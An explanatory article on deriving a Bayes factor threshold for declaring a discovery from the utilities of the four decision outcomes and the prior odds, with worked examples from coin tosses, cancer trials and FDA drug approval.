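# Choosing a Bayes factor threshold for declaring a discovery by maximising expected utility, and the false and true discovery rates that follow

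## What a Bayes factor says, and what it leaves undecided

A Bayes factor is a ratio that compares how well two hypotheses predicted the same data. Researchers use it to test whether an effect exists, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and many prefer it to the p-value. It measures evidence on a continuous scale, but a researcher must either claim a discovery or hold back, and either choice can turn out well or badly. In statistical decision theory, the researcher assigns a value to each possible outcome and uses those values to derive the smallest Bayes factor at which claiming a discovery is worthwhile. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues, 2021) sets out this approach for the cognitive sciences, drawing on older Bayesian decision theory and on earlier work by its co-author Michael Betancourt.

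### Marginal likelihoods and their ratio

Let H0 be the hypothesis that the effect is absent and H1 the hypothesis that it is present. H0 usually fixes some parameter at a single value, often zero. H1 leaves the parameter free, so it needs a prior, a probability distribution over the parameter's possible values, chosen without using the data under test.

Each value of a free parameter predicts the data differently, so H1 has no single prediction to check. The Bayesian solution is to average. For every possible value θ of the parameter, take the probability of the observed data y, weight it by the prior probability of that value, and add up the results:

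p(y | H1) = ∫ p(y | θ, H1) p(θ | H1) dθ

Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. (For continuous measurements, probability densities take the place of probabilities.) The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods:

BF10 = p(y | H1) / p(y | H0)

A BF10 of 5 means that the data were five times as probable under H1 as under H0, and a BF10 of 1/5 means the reverse. A Bayes factor can therefore show evidence for H0, which a classical significance test cannot. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), a review of the method, describes molecular biologists who suspected an error-prone DNA repair mechanism in a strain of *E. coli*. Their theory implied that two proportions would be equal, which made it the null hypothesis. A chi-squared test failed to reject it, but they still did not know how strongly their data supported it.

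A textbook chapter also titled *Bayes factors*, based on the manuscript by Schad and colleagues, gives an example with 80 successes in 100 trials. Under H1, the success rate is unknown and has a Beta(4, 2) prior, which mildly favours rates above one half. Averaging the probability of exactly 80 successes over that prior gives a marginal likelihood of 0.02. The chapter compares this model with other flexible ones, but we can also compare it with an H0 that fixes the rate at one half, as for a fair coin. Under H0, the probability of exactly 80 successes is the number of ways to arrange them among the 100 trials, times one half to the power of 100, or about 4.23 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing 0.02 by this gives a Bayes factor of about 47 million in favour of H1.

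With a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, each count from 0 to 100 successes has the same probability, 1/101 or 0.0099, and the Bayes factor drops to about 23 million. The choice of prior can matter much more in other problems. A classical likelihood ratio uses only the best-fitting rate, here 0.8, and comes to about 235 million. The Bayes factors are smaller because they also average over rates that make 80 successes unlikely. A hypothesis that allows many outcomes has to spread its probability among them, so it gains less support when one of them occurs.

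Few real studies have such lopsided results. Under the Beta(4, 2) prior, 60 successes in 100 would give a Bayes factor of 1.6, and 50 would give 0.16, which favours the fixed rate by about six to one.

### From evidence to probability

A Bayes factor of 10 is easy to misread as a ten-to-one chance that the effect is real. That chance also depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand. The relation is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of H1 divided by the probability of H0:

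posterior odds = BF10 × prior odds

The prior odds, O, describe belief before seeing the data, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces this form of Bayes' theorem to a 1921 paper by Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who later built a theory of testing on it. The name "Bayes factor" came later, and Kass and Raftery attribute it to I. J. Good, who reported that Alan Turing had arrived at the method independently of Jeffreys.

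A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of H1 multiplies the prior odds, O, by 10. If H0 and H1 were equally probable at the start, O is 1, the posterior odds are 10, and the probability of H1 is 10/11, or 91%. If the effect was initially unlikely, with prior odds of 1/10, the same evidence gives posterior odds of 1 and a probability of 50%, so a claim that the effect exists would be as likely to be false as true.

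*The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) contains a more extreme case, in which the data raise the probability of a hypothesis a thousandfold, but only from one in a million to one in a thousand. The paper uses the relative belief ratio, which divides the posterior probability by the prior probability instead of working with odds. The Bayes factor is almost identical, at 1,001, which is well into the range labelled decisive on the usual verbal scale.

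Converting a Bayes factor into a posterior probability assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true. Schad and colleagues point out that if neither is, the posterior probability can't be read as the probability that a hypothesis is true. The Bayes factor still compares how compatible the data are with each hypothesis's predictions.

### Jeffreys's scale and the habit of ten

The best-known guide to reading a Bayes factor comes from an appendix to Jeffreys (1948), *Theory of Probability*, a book first published in 1939. Jeffreys put H0 in the numerator, so his figures are the inverse of BF10. The middle column below shows his grades converted to BF10. The labels in the right column come from a later revision, which rounds the boundaries to 3 and 30. StatLect's *Jeffreys scale* distinguishes this revision from the original, but Schad and colleagues make the common mistake of attributing the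 later labels to Jeffreys.

| BF10 | Jeffreys's wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | Not worth more than a bare mention | Anecdotal |
| 3.2 to 10 | Substantial | Moderate |
| 10 to 32 | Strong | Strong |
| 32 to 100 | Very strong | Very strong |
| Above 100 | Decisive | Extreme |

Jeffreys singled out a Bayes factor of 10 as the point from which researchers can have "strong confidence that a result will survive future investigation". In basic research, it is now common to declare a discovery once the Bayes factor passes 10. Schad and colleagues call this practice a heuristic, a convention without a derivation.

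Jeffreys drew up his tables for two hypotheses that start out equally probable, a condition people often overlook. In that case, a Bayes factor of 10 gives a 91% probability that the effect is real. If the prior odds are 1/10, the same "strong" Bayes factor gives a probability of 50%.

Other statisticians have used different cutoffs. Kass and Raftery merged two of Jeffreys's grades and then proposed a variant that reserves "strong" for values above 20 and "very strong" for values above 150. A Bayes factor of 15 is therefore strong for Jeffreys but only positive for Kass and Raftery. *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (2022) compares these scales with two others. Goodman calls 10 moderate and 20 strong. Royall reasoned from draws of black balls, each of which doubles the ratio, and called three in a row (a ratio of 8) fairly strong and five (a ratio of 32)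 strong. The paper concludes that no objective scale is yet available. *How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023) finds no good supporting argument for Jeffreys's scale and says that equal Bayes factors in two very different problems need not represent equally strong evidence. Kass and Raftery offered their own categories only as a rough description of scientific standards.

### Why a scale of evidence is not a rule for action

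Even a scale that everyone accepted would not determine when to act. Jenkins (2020), in *Using evidence to make decisions*, asks what "decisive" evidence is supposed to decide. Betting a dollar and committing the D-Day landing forces are both decisions, but nobody would demand the same evidence for each. Kass and Raftery report that one author wanted posterior odds of guilt of at least 1,000 for forensic evidence to be conclusive on its own in a criminal trial, ten times the threshold for "decisive" on Jeffreys's scale. These cases differ in how bad it would be to be wrong, and the Bayes factor contains no information about that.

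A fixed cut-off also turns small differences in the data into opposite actions. In the coin example with the Beta(4, 2) prior, 63 successes in 100 give a Bayes factor of 6.7 and 64 give 11.8. The Bayes factor less than doubles, but the extra success moves the researcher from declaring nothing to declaring a discovery. Jeffreys advised readers to ignore corrections that changed his ratio by less than a factor of two, because decisions that depended on them would be "highly doubtful in any case".

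Chance changes the Bayes factor much more than that. Jenkins simulated a noisy spectral line and compared two shapes for it. One simulated data set favoured one shape by odds of 335 to 1, which surprised him given the quality of the data. When he repeated the simulation 1,000 times, the results fell into every category of evidence from "bare mention" to "decisive". This was a single example with a weak signal, and Jenkins has only heuristic arguments that such a spread is typical. Still, it is a reason to ask how often a given cut-off would lead to a wrong claim.

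Bayesian statistics separates inference, the weighing of evidence, from decision. Betancourt, in *Calibrating Model-Based Inferences and Decisions* (2018), considers this an advantage because it makes the assumptions behind each explicit. Jeffreys made the same separation, confining his theory to what it is reasonable to believe and treating what people want as a separate problem. But he granted that a practical man choosing a course of action must consider both the probability of a result and its value to him.

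### The four outcomes and their utilities

A researcher either declares a discovery or does not, and either H0 or H1 is true, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers in the table are example values from Schad and colleagues, who stress that they are arbitrary.

| | H1 true: effect present | H0 true: effect absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Declare a discovery** | True discovery, U_TD = 1 | False discovery, U_FD = −1.5 |
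| **Withhold** | False rejection, U_FR = −0.5 | True rejection, U_TR = 0.5 |

"Rejection" here means turning down the discovery claim. In classical testing it means nearly the opposite, since a researcher who rejects the null hypothesis is claiming an effect.

The two-way choice is a simplification. Betancourt distinguishes claiming that the effect is absent from making no claim, for example by leaving a study unpublished, and warns that ignoring the second option can distort the calculation. Schad and colleagues suspect that discovery decisions in the cognitive sciences may often be premature. A researcher can instead report only the Bayes factor and let readers apply their own values.

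Each U in the table is a utility, a number that expresses how good or bad an outcome is for the decision-maker. Some authors, including Betancourt, work mainly with losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed. Utility is not the same as money. Jeffreys recalls the Petersburg problem, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins £1 if that happens on the first toss, £2 on the second, £4 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds 50 pence to the average winnings, so the average is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli explained this by arguing that the worth of a pound depends on how many pounds a person already has.

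The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In Bayesian decision theory, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility under the posterior probabilities.

Take the example utilities and a Bayes factor of 10 again. At prior odds of 1 the probability of H1 is 10/11, and the two actions compare as follows:

declare: 10/11 × 1 + 1/11 × (−1.5) ≈ 0.77

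withhold: 10/11 × (−0.5) + 1/11 × 0.5 ≈ −0.41

Declaring is clearly better. At prior odds of 1/10, however, the same Bayes factor of 10 gives H1 a probability of one half. Declaring then has an expected utility of −0.25 and withholding has 0, so the researcher should withhold, even though the data and the "strong" evidence are the same. Had the Bayes factor been 20, the probability of H1 would have been two thirds, and declaring would again have been better, with an expected utility of 0.17 against −0.17 for withholding. For these utilities and prior odds, the threshold for a discovery therefore lies between 10 and 20.

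## From four utilities to a threshold

For the example utilities and prior odds of 1/10, trying two Bayes factors showed that the threshold lies between 10 and 20. A few lines of algebra give the exact threshold for any utilities.

### The derivation

Let p be the posterior probability of H1, which leaves 1 − p for H0. The expected utilities of the two actions are then:

declare: p × U_TD + (1 − p) × U_FD

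withhold: p × U_FR + (1 − p) × U_TR

Declaring is at least as good as withholding when the upper expression is no smaller than the lower one. Gathering the terms for H1 on the left and those for H0 on the right gives:

p × (U_TD − U_FR) ≥ (1 − p) × (U_TR − U_FD)

Each bracket compares the two actions in one state of the world. If the effect is real, declaring it instead of withholding gains U_TD − U_FR. If there is no effect, declaring loses U_TR − U_FD. Now divide both sides by 1 − p and by the gain:

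p / (1 − p) ≥ (U_TR − U_FD) / (U_TD − U_FR)

The right-hand side is the utility ratio, R: what a wrong declaration costs relative to what a right one gains. The left-hand side is the posterior odds, which equal BF10 × O. Dividing by the prior odds leaves the rule:

declare a discovery when BF10 ≥ R / O

The threshold, k, is R/O. In terms of probability, the same rule is to declare when p is at least R/(1 + R).

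The rule holds only if U_TD is greater than U_FR and U_TR is greater than U_FD, so that under either hypothesis the right action is better than the wrong one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a paper on automatic classification, calls these the "reasonableness" conditions. If only the first fails, a true discovery is worth no more than a missed one, and the researcher should never declare a discovery. If only the second fails, a false discovery is worth at least as much as rightly holding back, and the researcher should always declare one. If both fail, the inequality reverses and the researcher should declare a discovery when the evidence for it is weak, which probably means that the table of utilities contains a mistake.

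### Two sets of utilities

Schad and colleagues use a second set of example utilities, with a much heavier penalty for false discoveries: 10 for a true discovery, −50 for a false discovery, 5 for a true rejection and −5 for a false rejection. Declaring a false discovery therefore gives 5 − (−50) = 55 less utility than withholding the claim, and declaring a true one gives 10 − (−5) = 15 more. The ratio of this loss to this gain is 55/15, or about 3.67. The table compares this set with the milder utilities from the previous section.

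| U_TD, U_FD, U_TR, U_FR | R | Required probability of H1 | Threshold at prior odds of 1 | Threshold at prior odds of 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −50, 5, −5 | 3.67 | 79% | 3.67 | 37 |
| 1, −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.33 | 57% | 1.33 | 13.3 |

The researcher must either declare a discovery or withhold the declaration, so the value of declaring depends on the utility of withholding. Dividing the loss of 50 by the gain of 10 to get 5 leaves this out.

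The required probability does not change with the prior odds. A researcher with the harsher utilities always needs to be 79% sure, but needs more evidence to reach that level when the effect is less plausible. Under both the harsher and the milder utilities, a Bayes factor of 10 is enough at even prior odds but too little at prior odds of 1/10.

Schad and colleagues do not use this formula. They look for the best threshold by simulation.

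### The rule in the textbooks

Statisticians have long taught this rule in terms of losses. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (Robert and Rousseau, 2010) describes the general method of minimising expected loss and refers readers to textbooks by James Berger and by Robert for the details. *Hypothesis Testing* (2012), a set of Duke University lecture slides, applies the method to two hypotheses. It assigns a loss of w0 to a false discovery, w1 to a missed effect and zero to a correct decision. The best test then rejects H0 when the probability of H1 exceeds w0/(w0 + w1), which is the rule above with R equal to w0/w1.

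*A Decision-Theoretic Formulation of Fisher's Approach to Testing* (Rice, 2010) contrasts how classical and Bayesian testing trade off false discoveries against missed effects. A frequentist sets a limit on the rate of false discoveries and then looks for the test that misses the fewest real effects. A Bayesian instead states how bad one error is relative to the other, and the error rates follow from that.

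The derivation concerned a single observed data set, but the rule is also the best policy over many. Robert and Rousseau note that choosing the best decision for each data set also minimises the expected loss over all the data sets that the model and prior might produce. Always applying the threshold R/O therefore gives a researcher an average utility at least as high as any other rule based on the same data. This is guaranteed only if the priors and the model are right.

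### Why only the ratio matters

Suppose a university pays its researchers a bonus worth 3 units whenever the effect they studied turns out to be real, whether or not they announced it. In the harsher example, U_TD rises from 10 to 13 and U_FR from −5 to −2. The difference is still 15, so the threshold doesn't change. Adding a constant to both utilities under H0 doesn't change it either. Nor does multiplying all four utilities by the same positive number, which only changes the unit of measurement.

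We can use these freedoms to simplify any table of utilities. Subtracting 10 from both entries under H1 and 5 from both under H0 turns the harsher example into a loss of 15 for a missed effect, a loss of 55 for a false discovery and zero for either correct decision. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, use this step to reduce every two-way cost table to two losses. Dividing both losses by 15 then gives a loss of 1 for a missed effect and 3.67 for a false discovery. Lecture notes by Henrik Hult start from this form, with a loss of 1 for one error and c for the other. A researcher therefore only needs to decide how many missed effects would be as bad as one false discovery.

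Adding a constant to the utilities of only one action changes R. If the fees and labour of publishing a discovery reduce utility by 1 unit, U_TD falls to 9 and U_FD to −51, while the utilities of withholding stay the same. R becomes 56/14, or 4.

The constants that do not change the threshold still affect the total. Elkan criticises a cost table published with a data set of German loan applicants. The table assigns the bank a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. Elkan points out that refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant is, so both kinds of refusal should have the same entry. The table does misstate the bank's results, but subtracting 1 from both entries for customers who would repay corrects it without changing the lending decisions.

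Prior odds and utilities are also interchangeable, as Ling and Sheng point out for classifiers. Here, halving the prior odds raises the threshold exactly as much as doubling R. If we know only that a colleague demands a Bayes factor of 10, we can't tell whether the colleague doubts the effect or is especially averse to making a false claim.

### Why sample size does not enter

R describes what the outcomes are worth, and O describes belief before the data. Neither depends on the number of observations, so the threshold doesn't either. *Bayesian Statistics for Genetics* (2023), a course lecture on testing, likewise says that losses depend on the decision and the truth, but not on the sample size. With a bigger study, the Bayes factor tends to be further from 1, so it passes the same threshold more often when the effect is real and less often when it is not.

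A fixed significance level behaves very differently. The Duke slides test a mean of 0 (H0) against a mean of 1 (H1) at the 1% level, using measurements with a standard deviation of 1. Because each hypothesis specifies a single mean, the Bayes factor is just the ratio of the two likelihoods, and every cut-off for the sample mean corresponds to a cut-off for the Bayes factor. The last column of the table adds the sample mean needed to reach a fixed Bayes factor of 3.67.

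| Observations | Sample mean needed at the 1% level | Bayes factor at that point | Sample mean needed for a Bayes factor of 3.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 6.21 | 1.80 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.51 |

With 100 observations, a sample mean of 0.23 counts as a significant result in favour of H1, although it is much closer to 0 than to 1 and about 400 billion times as probable under H0. At even prior odds, this policy is sensible only if missing a real effect is 400 billion times as bad as announcing a false one. With a fixed Bayes factor threshold, the cut-off for the sample mean approaches 0.5, halfway between the hypotheses, as the sample grows.

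Rice gives two reasons why sample size might still matter indirectly. Researchers may plan a large study because they expect any effect to be tiny, or a small one because nobody cares much about the answer. The expectation belongs in the prior and the indifference in the utilities. Sample size is therefore a clue to O or R, but the researcher should state these directly.

More seriously, the derivation gives every true discovery the same value, however large the effect. The Duke slides mention that losses could instead depend on the parameter. The researcher would then have to average the utility of a discovery over the posterior distribution of the effect. That distribution changes with the data and narrows as they accumulate, so a single threshold for the Bayes factor would no longer be exact.

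### What the conventions imply

Schad and colleagues say that conventional thresholds define implicit utility functions, which can be read off by solving the formula for R. A researcher who uses a threshold k at prior odds O is acting as if R were k × O. At even prior odds, a cut-off of 10 implies that a false discovery is ten times as bad as a missed one. At prior odds of 1/10, the same cut-off implies that the two errors are equally bad. A laboratory that uses it for both safe and speculative hypotheses is therefore giving false discoveries less weight, relative to missed ones, when the hypothesis is speculative.

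With the harsher example utilities, a Bayes factor threshold of 10 would maximise expected utility only if the prior odds of H1 were 0.37, a prior probability of 27%.

Jenkins fixed the prior odds at 1/10 and tried loss-to-gain ratios of 1/10, 1 and 10, which the rule turns into thresholds of 1, 10 and 100. Jenkins found that Jeffreys's grades make sense when the loss is ten times the gain, and Jeffreys's "decisive" grade does begin at 100. But Jenkins's measure can't be used to choose a threshold, because it improves whenever the threshold goes up. It is the average payoff of the claims that a researcher makes, with no penalty for missed effects.

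Another common convention is to choose whichever hypothesis is more probable after seeing the data. Betancourt shows that this puts the threshold at the inverse of the prior odds, 1/O, which means that R is 1. The convention therefore requires only that the two utility differences be equal, U_TR − U_FD = U_TD − U_FR. The four utilities can all be different. For example, utilities of 10 and −5 under H1 and 5 and −10 under H0 make both differences 15. The Duke slides state the condition correctly, as equal losses for the two errors. Schad and colleagues describe the convention as "optimal if all of the possible decision-truth combinations have equal utility", which is wrong if taken literally, because R would then be 0/0 and every rule would be equally good.

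When R is below 1, it can be best to act as if the less probable hypothesis were true. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a payment loses the bank the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns it 2% if the payment is legitimate. For a payment of $1,000, refusing leaves the bank $1,020 better off than approving if the payment is fraudulent, and $40 worse off if it is legitimate. R is therefore 40/1,020, and the bank should refuse once the probability of fraud reaches about 4%.

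*Bayesian Statistics for Genetics* describes utilities under which one Bayes factor threshold would suit every prior. They involve a second parameter, drawn from the same prior but never updated by the data, and an error counts only if there is an effect under one parameter and not the other. The prior odds then cancel, and the threshold is the ratio of the two losses. This is an ingenious defence of a fixed threshold, but in effect it multiplies the loss from a false discovery by the prior probability of H1 and the loss from a missed effect by the prior probability of H0. False discoveries would therefore be penalised least when the claimed effects were least plausible, which few researchers would accept.

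### Claiming that there is no effect

The two-way choice treats making no claim and claiming absence as the same action, but in some fields they are different. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson announced the masses they had excluded as well as the evidence for a discovery. *A Bayesian Search for the Higgs Particle* (2015) derives a decision rule for both kinds of report from a loss function. It calibrates that function to match specified error rates, so it also works back from a convention to the losses.

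Suppose that claiming an effect has a utility of 10 if the effect is real and −50 if it is not, and that claiming no effect has a utility of 5 if there is no effect and −25 if there is one.

| | H1 true: effect present | H0 true: effect absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim presence** | 10 | −50 |
| **Stay silent** | 0 | 0 |
| **Claim absence** | −25 | 5 |

Setting silence to zero in both columns loses no generality, because a constant added to a whole column never affects the choice. Comparing each claim with silence gives two conditions:

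claim presence: 10p − 50(1 − p) ≥ 0, so the posterior odds must be at least 50/10 = 5

claim absence: 5(1 − p) − 25p ≥ 0, so the posterior odds must be at most 5/25 = 1/5

At even prior odds, the researcher should claim presence when BF10 is 5 or more, claim absence when it is 1/5 or less, and otherwise make no claim. For other prior odds O, the researcher should divide both thresholds by O.

Leaving out the option of silence would lower expected utility. With only the two claims available, the utility differences are 55 and 35, and the threshold for claiming presence falls to 55/35, or 1.57. At that threshold, the probability of H1 is 61% and either claim has an expected utility of −13.3, whereas silence has a utility of 0.

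The middle zone exists only because wrong claims have large negative utilities. If the utility were −5 for a false claim of presence and −2.5 for a false claim of absence, the limits would be 0.5 for presence and 2 for absence. The two ranges would then overlap, and at least one of the claims would always have a higher expected utility than making no claim.

Schad and colleagues describe a common three-way convention, in which a Bayes factor above 10 supports H1, one below 1/10 supports H0, and anything between is inconclusive. At even prior odds, these thresholds imply that a wrong claim for either hypothesis loses ten times as much utility as a right one gains.

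A sceptical prior can lead a researcher to announce that there is no effect without any evidence for that claim. At prior odds of 1/10, the thresholds in the example become 50 and 2. Data that favour neither hypothesis have a Bayes factor of 1, which is below 2, so the researcher should announce that there is no effect. This follows from the utilities, but a journal is unlikely to consider it a finding. To require evidence for any claim, silence must have the highest expected utility before the data arrive, which here means prior odds between 1/5 and 5. The lecture on genetics imposes a similar limit when the decision is about an effect's direction, so that nobody can announce a direction without seeing any data.

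The same lecture compares the three actions to the verdicts of Scots law: guilty, not proven and not guilty. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson framed testing as a choice between two hypotheses, so tests in their tradition have no equivalent of "not proven". In Ronald Fisher's significance tests, a negative result leads to no conclusion, so it can't serve as a verdict of "not guilty".

Rice builds a separate decision rule for Fisher's version, in which the researcher either reports an estimate of the effect or says nothing. The loss from reporting grows as the estimate gets further from the truth, and the loss from silence grows as the true effect gets further from zero. The best rule is to report when the posterior mean is enough posterior standard deviations from zero. If inaccuracy is weighted about five times as heavily as silence, the cut-off is close to two standard deviations, much like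 an ordinary test at the 5% level. The rule uses no Bayes factor, and the prior need not give any probability to an effect of exactly zero. Both rules maximise expected utility, but a Bayes factor threshold is for deciding whether an effect exists, while Rice's rule is for deciding whether an estimate is worth reporting.

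## Setting the utilities

The threshold R/O depends on the utility ratio, but few researchers have assigned a utility to a false discovery. The right value also varies with the kind of work. Schad and colleagues contrast introducing a life-saving therapy with doing basic research. Wrongly rejecting the therapy could be disastrous, while wrongly adopting it may do little harm. In basic research, a false claim may do serious damage, and missing a real effect matters less because later studies can still find it.

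The therapy example has no numbers attached, but we can invent some by moving the heavy penalty in the harsher example from false discoveries to missed ones. Suppose that rejecting a therapy that works has a utility of −50 and adopting one that does not work has a utility of −5. As before, adopting one that works has a utility of 10 and rejecting one that does not has a utility of 5. Adopting the therapy rather than rejecting it then gains 60 if it works and loses 10 if it does not, so R is 1/6. A doctor should adopt the therapy once the probability that it works reaches 14%, compared with 79% in the harsher example. At even prior odds, the doctor should adopt it even if the data favour H0 by five to one.

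Both judgements rest on assumptions about what happens next. A later study can find a missed effect only if somebody runs it, and a negative result may discourage others from trying. Adopting a useless therapy does little harm only if the therapy is harmless. In *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?*, Djulbegovic and Hozo (2007) describe the use of stem cell transplants for breast cancer. On the strength of early results, doctors gave tens of thousands of women an aggressive, toxic and very expensive treatment. Controlled trials later showed that it had no benefit over conventional chemotherapy and did more harm.

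### One question instead of four

Choosing four utilities is difficult, but the threshold depends on them only through R. The researcher can find R by choosing the probability of H1, p, at which they would be indifferent between declaring a discovery and withholding it. The two actions have the same expected utility at that probability, so R = p/(1 − p).

| Indifference probability | R, and threshold at prior odds of 1 | Threshold at prior odds of 1/10 |
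|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 |
| 80% | 4 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 95% | 19 | 190 |
| 99% | 99 | 990 |

Answers near the top of the scale need care, because 95% and 99% sound similar but differ fivefold in R. In a batch of 100 claims, each with a 95% probability of being true, about 95 will be right and five wrong. A researcher who is indifferent at 95% thinks the 95 true discoveries only just make up for the five false ones. One who would happily publish the whole batch has a lower indifference point. Some people may answer 95% out of habit, because of the 5% significance level. That level limits how often a test finds an effect when there is none, not the probability that a particular claim is true.

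Doctors use the same reasoning in decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether a predictive test is worth using. A doctor who would order a biopsy once the probability of cancer reaches 10% treats finding a cancer as nine times as valuable as avoiding an unnecessary biopsy, so R is 1/9. The method scores a test by its net benefit, which is the number of cancers it finds minus R times the number of unnecessary biopsies.

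In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A blood test selects 200 patients for biopsy, of whom 60 have the disease. With R at 1/9, which corresponds to a threshold probability of 10%, the net benefit is 60 − 140/9, or about 44. Biopsying everyone gives 100 − 900/9 = 0, the same as biopsying nobody. The blood test is the best of the three policies at any threshold probability between 5% and 30%, so a doctor who would set the threshold at 10% and one who would set it at 20% can agree to use the test.

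A research group can handle disagreement about R in the same way. If its members' values range from 2 to 10 and the prior odds are even, all of them would declare a discovery at a Bayes factor above 10, and none would at a Bayes factor below 2. They need to agree on a value only if the Bayes factor falls between 2 and 10.

### Benefits and harms in a cancer trial

Djulbegovic and Hozo apply this rule to medical research. They were responding to an estimate by John Ioannidis that most published findings are false, and they asked when people should act on a finding that might be. Their net benefit, B, is U_TD − U_FR and their net harm, H, is U_TR − U_FD, so B/H is 1/R. In their terms, the required probability is:

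1 / (1 + B/H)

Djulbegovic and Hozo's example is a trial for cancer of the oesophagus that compared radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy plus chemotherapy. The investigators planned to enrol 150 patients but stopped at 121, because 88% of the patients on radiotherapy alone had died, against 59% of those on the combined treatment. The combined treatment had killed 2% of its patients. Djulbegovic and Hozo put the net benefit (B) at 88 − 59 − 2 = 27 percentage points and the harm (H) at 2, which makes B/H 13.5 and the required probability 7%. In a worst case, with 12% of patients dying from the treatment, B/H falls to 17/12, or 1.4, and the required probability rises to 41%. They estimated the probability that the combined treatment was better at 95% in the best case and 80% in the worst, both above the required probability.

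They still suspected that the trial might have stopped too early, because in the worst case the confidence interval for the probability (61% to 99%) overlaps the one for the threshold (11% to 72%). The intervals need not be separate for a decision based on expected utility, which already averages over the uncertainty. A better reason for doubt is that the benefit figure comes from the trial's own interim results, and trials that stop early because of a striking result tend to exaggerate the effect.

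Djulbegovic and Hozo add a second test, based on regret. If a finding has probability p, accepting it carries an expected regret of (1 − p) × H. Someone who will tolerate losing a fraction r of the benefit should accept the finding only if this regret is no more than r × B, so p must be at least 1 − r × B/H. In the worst case for the cancer trial, a tolerance of 30% requires a probability of at least 58%, and a tolerance of 10% requires at least 86%. The estimated probability of 80% meets the first requirement but not the second. Someone with no tolerance for regret could accept only findings that were certain. But if someone finds a wrong claim especially painful, they can include that pain in U_FD, and the ordinary threshold is then enough.

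### Measuring what errors cost

Drug approval is well suited to measuring utilities because both kinds of error affect patients' health. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used US data on the burden of disease to compare the harm of approving an ineffective drug with that of rejecting an effective one. The usual standard of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. The chance that minimised expected harm was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, a terminal illness with no existing therapies, and below 2.5% for less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer. These percentages come from the same weighing of errors as R, but they are not values of R because the best significance level also depends on the design of the trial.

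FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) allows this kind of analysis. A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if the posterior probability that the drug's benefit exceeds some minimum is high enough. Under the draft, a company can choose the required probability by matching it to the conventional error rate, by judging directly whether the remaining chance of an ineffective drug is small enough, or by minimising the expected loss from approving ineffective drugs and refusing effective ones. The draft doesn't quantify those losses, but every required probability implies a ratio R between them. For example, a required probability of 98% implies an R of 49.

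The FDA issued a further draft in June. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the agency may sometimes accept evidence weaker than the 2.5% level, but it warns that this level may be too weak for a drug that was unlikely to work in the first place. This warning is consistent with the formula R/O, which gives a higher threshold when the prior odds are lower.

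Some utility functions penalise errors and give correct decisions a value of zero. *Data Gluttony* (2025) points out that every study then has a negative expected utility, so a rational researcher would never run another one. Such a function can still give the right threshold, but it can't be used to decide whether a study is worth running. The paper suggests measuring a study's effect on social welfare instead, for example in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life.

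Basic research has no such obvious unit. Schad and colleagues wonder whether the number of citations a false finding attracts could measure its harm, but they know of no established procedure. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) counts studies and errors instead. It estimates that psychology before its recent reforms needed about 29 studies for each genuine discovery, and that research on candidate genes, which tests genes chosen in advance for a link to some trait, needed about 100 and produced nearly five false positives for every true one. These counts are not utilities, but at that ratio of false to true claims, anyone who thinks the candidate-gene claims did more good than harm has to believe that R is below about 1/5.

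### Whose utilities count

These estimates count losses to patients or to science as a whole, but the people who make a claim also have their own interests. Suppose that publishing a discovery is worth 10 to its author whether or not it is true, and that withholding it is worth nothing. A refutation would lower the author's utility by 30, but other researchers refute only one false claim in ten. The author's expected utility for a false discovery is then 10 − 3 = 7. Declaring is better for the author than withholding even when there is no effect, so the author should declare a discovery regardless of the data. For R to reach 1, a refutation would have to lower the author's utility by 200, twenty times what the publication is worth.

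A journal can impose a stricter threshold than its authors would choose. Schad and colleagues suggest that research communities could agree on utility functions, and that editors could use them to run separate publication categories for riskier and more conservative claims.

*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies the conflict between a regulator and a drug company that knows more about its drug and has a reason to exaggerate. The company has to pay for the trial, and its willingness to do so is evidence of what it believes. If a trial costs $50 million and approval would bring in $1 billion, the company can expect to break even only if it believes the chance of approval is at least 5%. If an ineffective drug has at most a 0.0625% chance of passing, the regulator can then calculate, without a prior of its own, that the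 probability that an approval is false is at most 0.0625/5, or 1.25%.

The table gives this upper limit for two approval policies. One requires two successful trials, each with a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug, and the other requires one successful trial at a 0.5% level.

| Revenue if approved | Two trials | One stricter trial |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.25% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 12.5% | No useful limit |
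| $100 billion | No useful limit | No useful limit |

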